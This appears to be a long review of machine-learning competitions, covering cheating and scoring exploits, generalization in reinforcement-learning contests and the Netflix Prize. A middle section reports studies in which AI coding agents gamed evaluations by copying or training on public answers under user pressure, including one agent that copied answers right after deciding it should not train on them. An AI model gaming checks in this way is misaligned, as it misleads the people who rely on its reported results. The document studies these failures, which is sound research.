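PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly a pet would find a home. The site wanted to use the winning entries to help shelters write better profiles. The first-place team, BestPetting, scored 0.912 out of a possible 1 and received $10,000.

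Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the cheating was discovered nine months after the win. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, was helping PetFinder.my put the winning entries to use when he noticed that BestPetting's code contained answers to the test. The team had probably scraped them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. It had encoded the answers and hidden the decoding step within layers of functions with generic names like "process". According to PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, the entry used only some of the answers so that its score would look realistic. Minixhofer calculated that without them it would have scored about 0.43 and placed roughly 100th.

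Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it held mainly responsible. Using a separate final test did not prevent the cheating, because the team had answers to that test too. The cheating was discovered only because someone tried to use the entry, which many hosts never do. The rules required winners to license their code as open source but not to publish it, and Minixhofer argued that requiring publication would prevent such cases.

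Other winners have been open about looking up answers. The IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, also on Kaggle, asked entrants to predict links between users of the photo site Flickr, whose identities the hosts had removed. The winners, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein, explain in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) that they were able to "game the competition" by collecting their own copy of the Flickr network and matching it to the contest's anonymous one. This identified the users in much of the test set, so they could check which links existed.

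Organisers can replace a test if they learn of a problem in time. Roelofs and colleagues mention a Kaggle contest on cancer treatment in which a team found the test data and its answers on a public website. The organisers released a second test set for the final stage.

An entrant can sometimes work out the test answers from leaderboard scores. Each submission gives the boosting attack very little information, but some metrics, such as log loss, reveal much more. Log loss is the average of −log p over the test items, where p is the probability the entry gave to the correct answer.

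Suppose every answer is 0 or 1, and an entrant submits a probability of 1/2 for all but three items. For those three, the entrant submits probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17 that the answer is 1, which are odds of 2, 4 and 16 to 1. An answer of 1 rather than 0 lowers the total log loss by log 2 for the first item, 2 log 2 for the second and 4 log 2 for the third. Each of the eight combinations of answers therefore gives a different score, so the entrant can work out all three answers from the score of a single submission.

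*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) applied this idea to a real cancer-screening contest. Whitehill worked through the test set in small batches and, without training a model, achieved a perfect loss of zero in the first stage, ranking fourth of 848. The contest released its test data in two stages, so the first-stage answers were no use in the second.

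### A formula that made it pay to stop

The leaderboard for CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, had a flaw in its scoring formula, whereas in the earlier cases the entrants had information they should not have had.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define a route's score as the percentage completed times a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The routes are long and hazardous, and the cars in the 2024 contest could not drive them safely.

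Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024). Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies its penalty factor by I. If it stops after completing a fraction x of a route that is L kilometres long, its expected score is roughly

100 · x · I^(xL).

The completed distance grows linearly, but the penalty factor shrinks exponentially, so beyond a fraction x = −1/(L ln I) of the route, driving further lowers the score. For their own car, the researchers estimated that I was 0.43, on a route of length L of about 10.3 kilometres. The car would therefore score highest by stopping after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 kilometres. The formula gives a score of about 4.2 for stopping there and about 0.02 for driving to the end. At this route length, only a car with I above 0.907 would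 score highest by finishing.

Zimmerlin and colleagues made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres. On the official validation routes, its average completion fell from 69% to 11%, but its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. (The score without stopping was higher than the formula suggests, presumably because routes on which the car committed few infractions dominate the average.) Their entry won the 2024 contest's track that allowed maps and came second in the other, which allowed only sensors.

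The winner of the sensor track also stopped early. Renz, Chen and colleagues explain in *CarLLaVA* (2024) that their car stopped after a set distance, but only when steering nearly straight, because other vehicles might crash into a car parked in the middle of a junction. They tried several distances on the official test server and scored 3.93 when stopping after 1,300 metres, 4.49 after 1,800, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400.

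The score of 6.87 won the track, and the runner-up scored 5.18. Some of that lead was probably luck, since the winning score was the best of several attempts on the same secret routes. When Renz and colleagues submitted the same model three times with the same stopping distance, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3.

Early stopping clearly contributed to these scores, so both winners count as exploits of the test setup under the classes defined earlier. They were also serious driving systems. When Renz and colleagues trained the vision part of their model from scratch instead of starting from a pre-trained one, the score dropped to 0.45. The runner-up in the sensor track also stopped early, so early stopping alone can't explain why CarLLaVA beat it. CarLLaVA completed 18% of the route on average and the runner-up 11%, with similar penalties.

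No good entry completed more than about 18% of the route, so Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that they all stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. That inference seems too strong, because a car can also get stuck. UniAD, another driving system, completed only 1.4% of the validation routes when they ran it without a stopping rule.

The entrants disclosed the trick themselves, and the organisers responded by changing the formula. CARLA announced a new version of the leaderboard for March 2025, saying that early stopping went against its spirit because participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to improve their cars. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

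1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a weight for their severity. For a car with a steady rate of a weighted infractions per kilometre, the expected score is now roughly 100x / (1 + aLx), which always increases with x. Stopping could still pay just before an unusually dangerous stretch, but it is no longer a good general strategy.

### Splits that follow people

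DecMeg2014 was a Kaggle contest in which entrants had to tell, from a recording of the magnetic fields of a person's brain, whether the person was looking at a picture of a face or a scrambled face. Jiang explained in the announcement, *DecMeg2014 competition* (2014), that the aim was for a model trained on some people's recordings to work on other people's.

The organisers assigned each of the seven people in the test data to either the public or the private set, and the numbers of recordings suggest that three went into the public set and four into the private one. So the public leaderboard mostly measured how well an entry worked on three people, despite the large number of recordings.

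Roelofs and colleagues say that entrants exploited the difference between the two sets in some contests with splits of this kind, but they don't say that DecMeg2014's winner did. Splitting by person also suits the contest's aim better than splitting at random, which would put recordings from the same brain in both sets. On this evidence, DecMeg2014's public leaderboard was unreliable, and we can't tell from the record which class its winner belongs to.

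Another contest from 2014, on diagnosing schizophrenia from brain scans, had only 58 real patients and volunteers in its test data, again split by person. The winner, Solin (2014), chose a model by leaving out each person in the training data in turn, training on the rest, and testing on the person left out. The model's AUC on the public leaderboard was only 0.705, which discouraged Solin from tuning it further. Not tuning the model to fit this score helped Solin win, because the score was misleading. The AUC on the final test was 0.928, though with so few people in each half, much of the difference could be luck.

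Entrants can exploit a poorly randomised experiment even when the training and test data are properly split. If everyone in a study sees the same pictures in the same order, an entrant can copy the answers for one person to another. In a 2016 brain-decoding contest, Barachant and King found that the hosts had not randomised the stimuli across people. The code page *Alexandre Barachant and Jean-Remi King's submission to the Competition 3 at Biomag2016* contains a main entry and a separate one, "for fun", that exploits this flaw, so readers can tell the two kinds of performance apart more easily than with most entries.

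### How often does it happen?

Well-known cases like these don't show how often winners exploit flaws. For ordinary contests, the closest figure comes from the appendices of the Kaggle meta-analysis, which single out 19 of the 120 contests because their public and private scores matched poorly. Three had very small test sets, and the other 16 had some irregularity in how the hosts split or released the data. Many of these irregularities may have helped nobody, so 16 is not a count of contests in which winners exploited a flaw. Comparing public and private scores would also miss a flaw like the patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008, which would have inflated both equally.

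OpenAI had a chance to count invalid entries in Parameter Golf, an eight-week contest in 2026. Entrants trained a language model to predict unseen web text as well as possible. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight processors. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents.

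Many submissions were small changes to the current leaders, which spread both good and bad ideas quickly. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other entrants' agents sometimes copied its idea and kept developing it. Invalid entries in such a contest are therefore not independent, and one early mistake can lead to dozens of them.

At times, OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for its staff to read. It built a bot on Codex, its coding agent, to screen new entries and flag some for human review. Staff also reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. Some accepted entries needed careful judgement, including one that kept training during the test, but only on passages it had already been scored on. OpenAI ruled this valid. The company has not published how many entries it rejected, so the contest illustrates the problem well but can't be used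 to estimate how often it occurs.

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of exploitation, though for a setting that differs from a contest. The researchers turned 34 Kaggle datasets into small software projects. In each project, an AI agent had access to training data and a public evaluation file that included the answers, but not to a private test set. The agent edited the code and received a public score, then a simulated user demanded a better one with messages such as "This still is not enough!!!" This continued for up to 30 rounds. The default instructions did not explicitly forbid using the public answers.

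Thirteen agents attempted each of the 34 tasks three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues called a run exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut in at least one round. They counted 403 such runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results section give 403.) Exploitation occurred in every task, and every agent except Llama 3.3 70B did it at least once. Most of the exploitative code either copied the answers into the predictions or trained on them.

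The count is probably somewhat too low. The language model GPT-5.4 made the final judgement on each suspicious round. Chen and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human annotators on 214 rounds and found that it had missed 15 exploits and raised two false alarms.

Stronger models exploited more often. The rank correlation between the agents' private scores and their rates of exploitation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the agents came from only four families of models. OpenAI's GPT models exploited in 61% of runs and Anthropic's Claude models in 27%, while the Llama and DeepSeek models together did so in less than 4%. With only 13 agents, it is hard to separate the effect of strength from the effect of how each company trains its models.

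To test the effect of pressure, Chen and colleagues varied the tone of the user's messages. They ran four agents on three tasks, once each, so there were 12 runs per tone:

| Tone of the user | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 | 19.67 |
| Firm | 7 | 8.17 |
| Insistent (the default) | 9 | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 5 | 12.17 |

Insistence seems to bring exploitation forward. The abusive user doesn't fit the trend, but with so few runs this may be chance.

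Clear instructions reduced exploitation much more than a polite tone did. In another comparison using the same agents and tasks, all 12 runs were exploitative under the default instructions. When the instructions told agents to treat the public answers as part of a held-out test, 9 of 12 runs were still exploitative. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, concluded from this reminder that it should not train on the answers, then copied them into its submission. When the instructions explicitly banned using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, only one of 12 runs was exploitative, although this result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 38%.

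The 30% figure does not apply to contest winners. Contest hosts normally withhold the answers, so entrants cannot copy them. Copying public answers also would not win a contest with a separate final test. In one task, an agent that copied the public answers got a perfect public score and a private score of zero.

Some rule-breaking raises the score on hidden data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. The rules allowed training only on a file of flights from 2005. A second file, of labelled flights from 2006, was for evaluation, and the final score came from a million other 2006 flights that no agent saw. No user pressed the agents for a better result.

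Of 312 runs, 10 (3%) broke the rules, either by training on the evaluation file or by calculating features from the flights they were supposed to predict. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka searched the code from every run, regardless of score, for these two violations and read each suspicious case. The runs that broke the rules included the seven highest scores. The best of them reached an AUC of 0.829 on the hidden flights, while the best run that followed the rules reached 0.770. Training on the evaluation file gave a model extra examples from the same year as the final test, so a hidden test set alone could not expose the violation.

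Rule-breaking can therefore be rare among all entries but common among winners. If a contest drew 20 entries at random from a pool like this one, a rule-breaking entry would win at least 36% of the time, and with 100 entries, about 90% of the time. Excluding the ten runs barely changed the spread between the agents' average scores, so an organiser who compared only averages could easily overlook those runs.

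## Did winning reinforcement learning agents cope with new levels and tasks?

Most winning agents still beat the baselines (the simple reference entries that organisers supply) on new levels of the game they had trained on. But their scores were often low, and very few contests tested a winning method on a different game.

### How an agent memorises a level

If a game always starts in the same state and responds the same way to the same button presses, an agent can do well by repeating one sequence of presses without looking at the screen. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that does roughly this in the Sonic the Hedgehog video games, where the player runs and jumps through an obstacle course. The program ignores the picture, tries sequences of simple movements, records the average reward of each, and replays the best ones more and more often.

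The script scored 1,904 points out of a possible 10,000. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does use the picture, scored 1,489 when trained on each test level separately. To discourage such scripts, the researchers had randomly delayed about a quarter of the button presses by a sixtieth of a second, which made the game slightly unpredictable.

Agents in the learning track of the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition did badly on new levels. Entrants got two levels of each of three simple arcade games for training, and the organisers kept three more levels of each game hidden. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) report in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* that even the best entries did no better in the evaluation than an agent that acted at random.

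Balla and colleagues trained agents with three versions of a standard algorithm to find out why. In Missile Command, the player has to stop missiles that always take the shortest path to a city. After training on the first two levels, the agents had memorised a route, so they won at least 98% of their games there but none on the third level and at most 2% on the fourth. They won every game on the fifth, but it has more cities than missiles, so the player can't lose.

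Randomness within a level makes this harder, and Balla and colleagues think it helps agents generalize, but it isn't always enough. In Zelda, where enemies wander at random, agents trained on the first and last levels won 60–90% of their games on those two levels and none on the other three.

Contest organisers have two main ways to test agents on new levels. They can hold some levels back for the final test, or have a program generate a new level for every game from a random number called a seed.

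### The OpenAI Retro Contest

OpenAI used the Sonic games for a two-month public contest in 2018. *Retro Contest* (2018) reports that 923 teams registered and 229 submitted an average of about 20 entries each. The public leaderboard used five levels that the organisers had made with a level editor. Entrants saw their score and a video of their agent playing, and OpenAI thought entrants could easily overfit to those levels.

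The organisers therefore replaced the whole test for the final. Once submissions had closed, they ran the latest entry from each of the top ten teams on 11 new levels made by skilled designers, three times per level with different random seeds.

The Sonic benchmark lets agents keep learning on the new levels during the test. An agent plays each level for a million time steps, or about 18 hours of game time, and its score is the average over all its attempts, including the early ones. Each attempt earns up to 9,000 points for distance and up to 1,000 for finishing quickly, so an average of 10,000 would require reaching the end instantly every time.

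The ranking changed in the final, but according to OpenAI "not to a large extent". The team that led the public leaderboard, Dharmaraja, also won the final with 4,692 points. The next four teams scored between 4,269 and 4,446. OpenAI's best baseline scored 4,070. It was a version of PPO trained first on all the training levels together and then on each test level.

The 16-point gap between second and third place is probably noise, since the learned baselines in *Gotta Learn Fast* have margins of error of roughly 40 to 170 points. The winner's 622-point lead over the baseline is much less likely to be due to luck.

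So the leaders had apparently not overfit the five public levels much, at least compared with one another. A drop in score from the public levels to the final ones would not have measured overfitting, because the final levels may have been harder or easier.

The winner scored less than half of the maximum and beat the baseline by 15%. Nichol and colleagues had four people practice on the training levels for two hours and then play each of the benchmark's own test levels for an hour. The people averaged 7,438, while the best baseline scored 3,128. That baseline did better on the contest's final levels, so those were probably somewhat easier, but people would presumably still have beaten the winner by a wide margin.

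The leading entries did surprisingly little of what the contest was meant to test, which was generalizing from previous experience. Dharmaraja did start from a network that had already learned the training levels, and added colour images, more button combinations and a reward for reaching new places. But the second-placed team, mistake, improved the settings of Rainbow, another standard algorithm, and trained it from scratch on each test level. Its entry brought a well-tuned way of learning to the new levels without any experience of other levels.

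OpenAI judged that the winning solutions were "general machine learning approaches rather than competition-specific hacks". The teams' descriptions support this, and Dharmaraja's entry counts as a general method under the classes defined earlier. OpenAI also took the result to suggest that one can't cheat through this problem. That is a stronger claim, and one contest isn't enough to establish it. Dharmaraja tried some Sonic-specific ideas that didn't work, but others might have.

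### Towers, arcade games and unseen tasks

Later contests varied more than the layout of a level:

| Contest | Material for training | New in the final test | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle Tower, 2019 | 100 towers | 5 towers | 19.4 floors of 100 | About 3 floors |
| Procgen, 2020 (generalization track) | 200 levels per game | 1,000 random levels per game; 4 of the 20 games hidden | 0.608 of 1 | 0.200 |
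| Neural MMO, 2023 | 1,297 tasks | 63 tasks, 256 maps | 25.2% of tasks | 6.4% |

The winners beat the baselines by far more than in the Retro Contest, but this partly reflects how weak the baselines were.

Obstacle Tower is a three-dimensional building full of puzzles and locked doors, with floors generated one at a time by a program. Its maker, the game-engine company Unity, found that people without video-game experience climbed 15 floors on average. The winner, Alex Nichol, who had co-written *Gotta Learn Fast*, trained one network to recognise objects such as boxes and doors, and another to imitate human players. Nichol then used PPO to improve the second network, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had learned by imitation.

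Unity compares the result with how experienced players perform. Songbin Choi, who placed third and became an expert at the game during the contest, estimated that humans reach around floor 30.

All the towers followed the same generation rules, so Unity calls the contest a test of "weak" generalization. A "strong" test would change the rules, for instance by using unfamiliar textures and lighting. Unity left that test out of the contest because its own baseline agents had failed it so badly. An agent that climbs 19 floors in a familiar style of tower might fail on the first floor if the style changes.

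The Procgen competition did test entries on new games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, by Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, reports that entrants submitted training code, which the organisers used to train a new agent from scratch on each of 16 public games and four that entrants had never seen. Each run was limited to 8 million time steps and two hours on one graphics processor. The agent then played 1,000 random levels of the game it had trained on. The training method therefore had to work on games that entrants couldn't have tuned it for, but no trained agent had to switch games.

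The winner, TRI, used an extension of PPO and shifted the images at random during training. The runner-up, MSRL, kept ordinary PPO, tuned its settings carefully, and penalised large weights in the network. These changes raised the score from the baseline's 0.200 to 0.529. Both teams used general methods. However, the final score is an average over all 20 games, so it is weak evidence of how the agents did on the four hidden games alone.

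In Neural MMO, 128 agents forage, fight and trade in a generated world, and each receives a task at the start. A language model converts the code that defines the task into a list of numbers, which the agent takes as an input. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that only 2.1% of the tasks overlapped between training and evaluation. The overlap was 22.3% if one counts only the type of goal, such as owning an item, and ignores details such as which item. The evaluation tasks therefore differed from the training tasks mostly in the type of goal.

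Two teams tied for first place, at 25.2% and 24.9%. The top five teams finished in the same order as in the preliminary evaluation, where each entry had played only with copies of itself. The final used different opponents and maps, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

The Orak Game Agent Challenge of 2025 tested language-model agents on four of the 12 video games in the *Orak* (2025) benchmark: Super Mario, Pokémon Red, StarCraft II and the number puzzle 2048. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* says that the final evaluation included hidden test cases and that final scores are typically lower than those on the live leaderboard. The winner of the open track scored 0.346 overall, with full marks in StarCraft II but 0.143 in Pokémon and 0.020 in 2048.

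The published weights add up to 0.9, so nobody could have scored 1. To exclude conventional game-playing programs, the organisers also set a game's score to zero if the agent hardly used its language model, and the winner lost its Super Mario score under this rule. The winning score therefore does not show that language models could manage only a third of the task.

### Hand-written knowledge

Writing expert knowledge of the game into an agent was very effective in the 2021 NetHack Challenge. NetHack is a text-based game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, and the organisers also rotated the type of character, so memorising one dungeon was useless. The organisers ran up to three submissions per finalist for 4,096 games each and ranked them by games won and then by median score, but no agent came close to winning a game.

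Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that hand-written bots took the top three places. The best bot had nearly three times the median score of the best entry in the neural-network track. That entry was a hybrid that learned how to fight but followed hand-written rules for nearly everything else. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the bots' advantage over neural approaches at more than fourfold. They later trained networks on a large set of games played by the winning bot. These networks improved on earlier fully neural agents, but making them larger did not close the gap.

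The winning bot, AutoAscend, follows hand-written rules. For example, it eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, eats rations when hungry if there are no such corpses, and prays as a last resort when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. These rules apply in every dungeon, so they carry over to new levels without any learning, but they would be useless in another game. AutoAscend is therefore specialised, but it still fits the contest's aim, since the contest explicitly allowed hand-written bots.

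Its median score was 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's. Human games that end in victory average about 7 million points.

Some finalists also pursued points in ways that made winning the game less likely. The median score depends heavily on how the weak characters do, so several teams kept their agents on the top levels of the dungeon, where monsters are less dangerous but food runs out. Others ended a game once it reached a certain score. Hambro and colleagues found signs of this in the second-placed bot and the best neural entry.

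MineRL, a series of contests in the building game Minecraft, tried to keep hand-written knowledge out of its agents. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) explains the ban by arguing that hand-engineered features "do not demonstrate fundamental algorithmic improvements". Agents had to obtain a diamond, which requires a long chain of materials and tools, and they earned points for each new item, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond.

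In the first round of the MineRL competition, teams submitted trained agents. In the second, they submitted training code, which the organisers ran from scratch with a limit of 8 million frames, or about 110 hours of play. In 2019, the organisers also gave the game new textures and altered the actions for this round. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the first round's top three teams appears in the second round's top nine, and that the eventual winner was fifth in the first round.

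That may not be a failure to generalize, because the entries changed between the rounds. A committee removed those that broke the rules, some teams may have dropped out, and the others kept improving their code. The winner's score rose from 29.6 to 61.6 in the supposedly harder round. The committee also needed more hours than expected to find hand-written behaviour by reading code.

In 2020, the organisers tried to make such behaviour impossible. They trained a network to convert each action and inventory reading into 64 numbers with no obvious meaning, but left the images unchanged. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, concluded that this "completely prevented" entrants from reshaping actions and engineering features. The team cit-ec.de won with 72.5 points, after placing fifth in the first round with 6.4.

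The organisers later disqualified the winner for breaking the rules, according to a footnote in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), but the paper doesn't specify which rule. The runner-up, with 39.6 points, became the top entry. An entry that breaks the rules can evidently get through disguised controls, retraining and code review, at least for a while.

The 2021 contest added a track that allowed almost any method, including hand-coding. The winner of that track, WinOrGoHome, scored 645.6 and found a diamond in 21 of 100 games. Team X3 had the best score in the restricted track, 77.0. Both tracks tested agents in unseen worlds.

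### What made winners transfer?

Training on varied levels has the best support as a way to help agents cope with new ones, and the clearest evidence comes from Procgen. Agents could train on unlimited levels in one track but only 200 per game in the other, with the same number of time steps in both. All ten finalists scored between 0.14 and 0.32 lower in the 200-level track. Teams could enter different code in the two tracks, which complicates the comparison, but the organisers' baseline also scored 0.17 lower.

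Teams that did well with unlimited levels didn't necessarily do well with few. TRI won both tracks, but the team that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200. Across the ten finalists, the rank correlation between the two tracks was only about 0.3.

The choice of levels can matter as much as their number. In the GVGAI game Seaquest, a submarine earns a large bonus for bringing four divers to the surface at once. One of the agents that Balla and colleagues trained on the first two levels won 15% of its games on the fourth level and 10% on the fifth. After training on the first and fourth levels instead, it won every game on all five. Divers appear five times as often on the fourth level, so the agent could discover what they were worth. (One of its three training runs failed to learn anything, and the researchers left it out.)

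In the Sonic benchmark, joint training on all training levels roughly doubled PPO's score on new levels, from 1,489 to 3,128. After about 50 million time steps, though, further joint training improved only the scores on the training levels. In Neural MMO, the two winners trained on 1,280 and 1,024 maps, compared with 128 for the baseline. They also changed the rewards and the network, so the extra maps may not explain their lead.

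Hidden final levels can't explain transfer on their own, since GVGAI had them and its entries still failed. Hidden levels do change which entries win, and they give entrants less reason to hard-code a route through the public levels. Entrants are still tempted to do so, however, and AIcrowd's grounds for disqualification in the Orak contest include using routes and coordinates written for the public version of a game.

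Retraining by the organisers mainly checks that a method can produce the agent its authors describe. It also lets a contest use hidden games, as Procgen did. When Choe and colleagues retrained the top five Neural MMO entries, four kept their ranks. The fifth did somewhat worse, which they attributed to an unlucky random seed. Retraining with a fresh seed removes the advantage of searching for good training seeds, which that entry's author had recommended as a practical shortcut while conceding that it doesn't make an agent more capable.

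Limits on domain knowledge seem to have made agents worse at new levels of the same game. In MineRL 2021, WinOrGoHome scored 645.6 in the open track and 23.0 in the restricted one, and X3 scored 442.4 and 77.0. Knowledge of Minecraft explains only part of the gap, because the open track also had no limit on training. WinOrGoHome used 2.5 billion frames in the open track, about 300 times the restricted track's allowance.

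Some steps are trivial to program but hard to learn. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that a programmer can script tool crafting with a single if-then statement, whereas a learning agent has to find the right action by chance at a moment that comes once per game.

These limits were meant to produce methods that also work outside Minecraft, but MineRL never tested whether they did. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that entrants still designed their methods around what they knew of Minecraft, and suggest training the entries on a second game. A ban on hand-coding makes it more plausible that a method is general, but only trying it on a new game can show that it is. Of these contests, Procgen came closest to such a test.

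### How current systems do

The scores from before 2025 are out of date. AI agents now write bots, which has changed the divide between hand-written bots and learning agents. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, access to it and an empty file. Each agent decided how long to experiment and wrote a program that plays without calling any AI model. Huang and Xiao then tested the program on instances of the game that the agent had never seen.

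One of the games was a dungeon game that its makers had never published, so no model could have read about it. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 470 of 480 unseen games, or 97.9%. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won 84.8%, and those by Anthropic's older, smaller Haiku 4.5 won none. Most models needed to practice in the game. Without practice, the best of them averaged at most 27% when writing a program in one attempt.

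Astra's programs also did well in much larger games. In StarCraft II, three of them each played 16 games on unseen maps against the strongest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat, and won 16, 5 and 12. Three others won all 48 of their test games in a version of Civilization.

Agents still have trouble when more than the map changes. When Huang and Xiao tested the Civilization programs in seven other set-ups, the programs won 74% of the games that reached a result, and a second opponent caused most of the losses. StarCraft programs that Astra developed against a weaker opponent won at most one of six games against the strongest.

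Current models can also play without writing a program. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave several models a searchable record of their own play, which raised their scores by 16 to 21 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The record also helped in NetHack. However, the test used public ARC-AGI-3 games, not hidden ones.

Coding agents still often fail to test on new levels. In 65 of the 91 dungeon game sessions that the agent ended itself, its last check of the program used only levels it had already tried. To test whether this matters, Huang and Xiao paused sessions and continued each in two copies, one with the old set of test levels and one with new levels.

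Nine of the twelve Fable 5 pairs finished, and in all nine the copy with new levels produced the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. There was no clear effect with two other models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was already winning nearly every game when the sessions split, and some copies of Sonnet 5 never used the test levels.

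## Did winning recommender systems work outside the contest?

Netflix paid $1 million for the winning entry in its rating-prediction contest but never put that entry into its product. The contest was nonetheless useful to Netflix, which adopted two algorithms from an earlier stage and was still using them years later.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix launched the contest in October 2006, when it was mainly a DVD-by-mail business. It published about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Entrants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings, for which they saw only the customer, the film and the date. Netflix had split these randomly into two halves without telling entrants which ratings were in which. It used the "quiz" half for the public leaderboard and kept the "test" half for the final evaluation. Teams could submit once a day.

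The metric was root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a program predicts 3.5, 4, 2 and 4.5 stars for four films that a customer rated 4, 4, 4 and 5. The errors are 0.5, 0, 2 and 0.5, their squares average 1.125, and the RMSE is about 1.06. The RMSE is higher than the average error of 0.75 because squaring gives most of the weight to the two-star error.

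According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), using each film's average rating as the prediction gives an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz half. Netflix's system, Cinematch, scored 0.9514 on the quiz half and 0.9525 on the test half. To win, a team had to beat Cinematch by 10% on the test half, which meant lowering the RMSE by less than a tenth of a star, to 0.8572.

One team beat Cinematch within a week, but reaching 10% took almost three years. Teams got most of the later gains by blending more and more models:

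| Entry | Models | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1 | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorization | 1 | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Blend of those two | 2 | 0.88 | about 7.5% |
| 2007 progress prize | 107 | 0.8712 | 8.4% |
| 2008 progress prize | 207 | 0.8616 | 9.4% |
| Grand prize, 2009 | Hundreds | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Two algorithms accounted for about three quarters of the final improvement, and hundreds of others supplied the rest. This estimate assumes that all the errors come from the quiz half.

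Two merged teams passed the target. The Ensemble led the public leaderboard with 0.8553, ahead of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos with 0.8554. On the test half they tied at 0.8567, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it submitted 20 minutes earlier.

The winner's error was 0.0013 higher on the test half than on the quiz half. Cinematch, which nobody had tuned to the leaderboard, had an error 0.0011 higher on the test half. So nearly all of the winner's gap came from the test half being slightly harder, and three years of daily feedback caused hardly any overfitting.

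### What Netflix used

Netflix used algorithms from the first year of its contest, as a reader of the blog FlowingData pointed out in a comment on a 2012 post. The post was headlined *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production*, which is the common story.

Amatriain (2013) gives Netflix's account in *Big & Personal*. The team that won the 2007 progress prize reported working more than 2,000 hours on its 107 algorithms and gave Netflix the source code. Netflix selected the two best-performing algorithms, matrix factorization and a restricted Boltzmann machine.

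Matrix factorization gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the film's matching number and adds the results. If a customer has the numbers 2 and −1 and a film has 0.5 and 0.3, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the program predicts 0.7 stars above the usual rating. During training, the program goes through the known ratings and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce each error. In a blog post, contestant Simon Funk described a way to do this on large datasets, which Amatriain calls one of the contest's most interesting findings. A restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of neural network, looks for hidden yes-or-no traits that would explain a customer's ratings.

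Neither algorithm was ready for use. The team had built both for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and neither could adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix solved both problems, put the algorithms into production, and was still using them in 2013. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

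Netflix also evaluated some of the new methods in the grand-prize blend. According to Amatriain, the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting them into production. The prize rules counted only accuracy, so a team had no reason to leave out a model that lowered the error by 0.0001.

There may not have been much accuracy left to gain. People can rate the same film differently from one day to the next, so no program can predict their ratings exactly. Amatriain notes that estimates of this limit on accuracy were fairly close to the prize threshold, which may be why the last small improvements took so much work.

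Another reason was that Netflix's business had changed by 2009. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that when Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. With streaming, Netflix could see what people watched, on which device, at what time of day, and which recommendations they ignored. It could now try to predict what a member would choose to play, and predicted star ratings became one input among many. Amatriain describes a simple version in which the program ranks films by a weighted sum of their popularity and the member's predicted rating.

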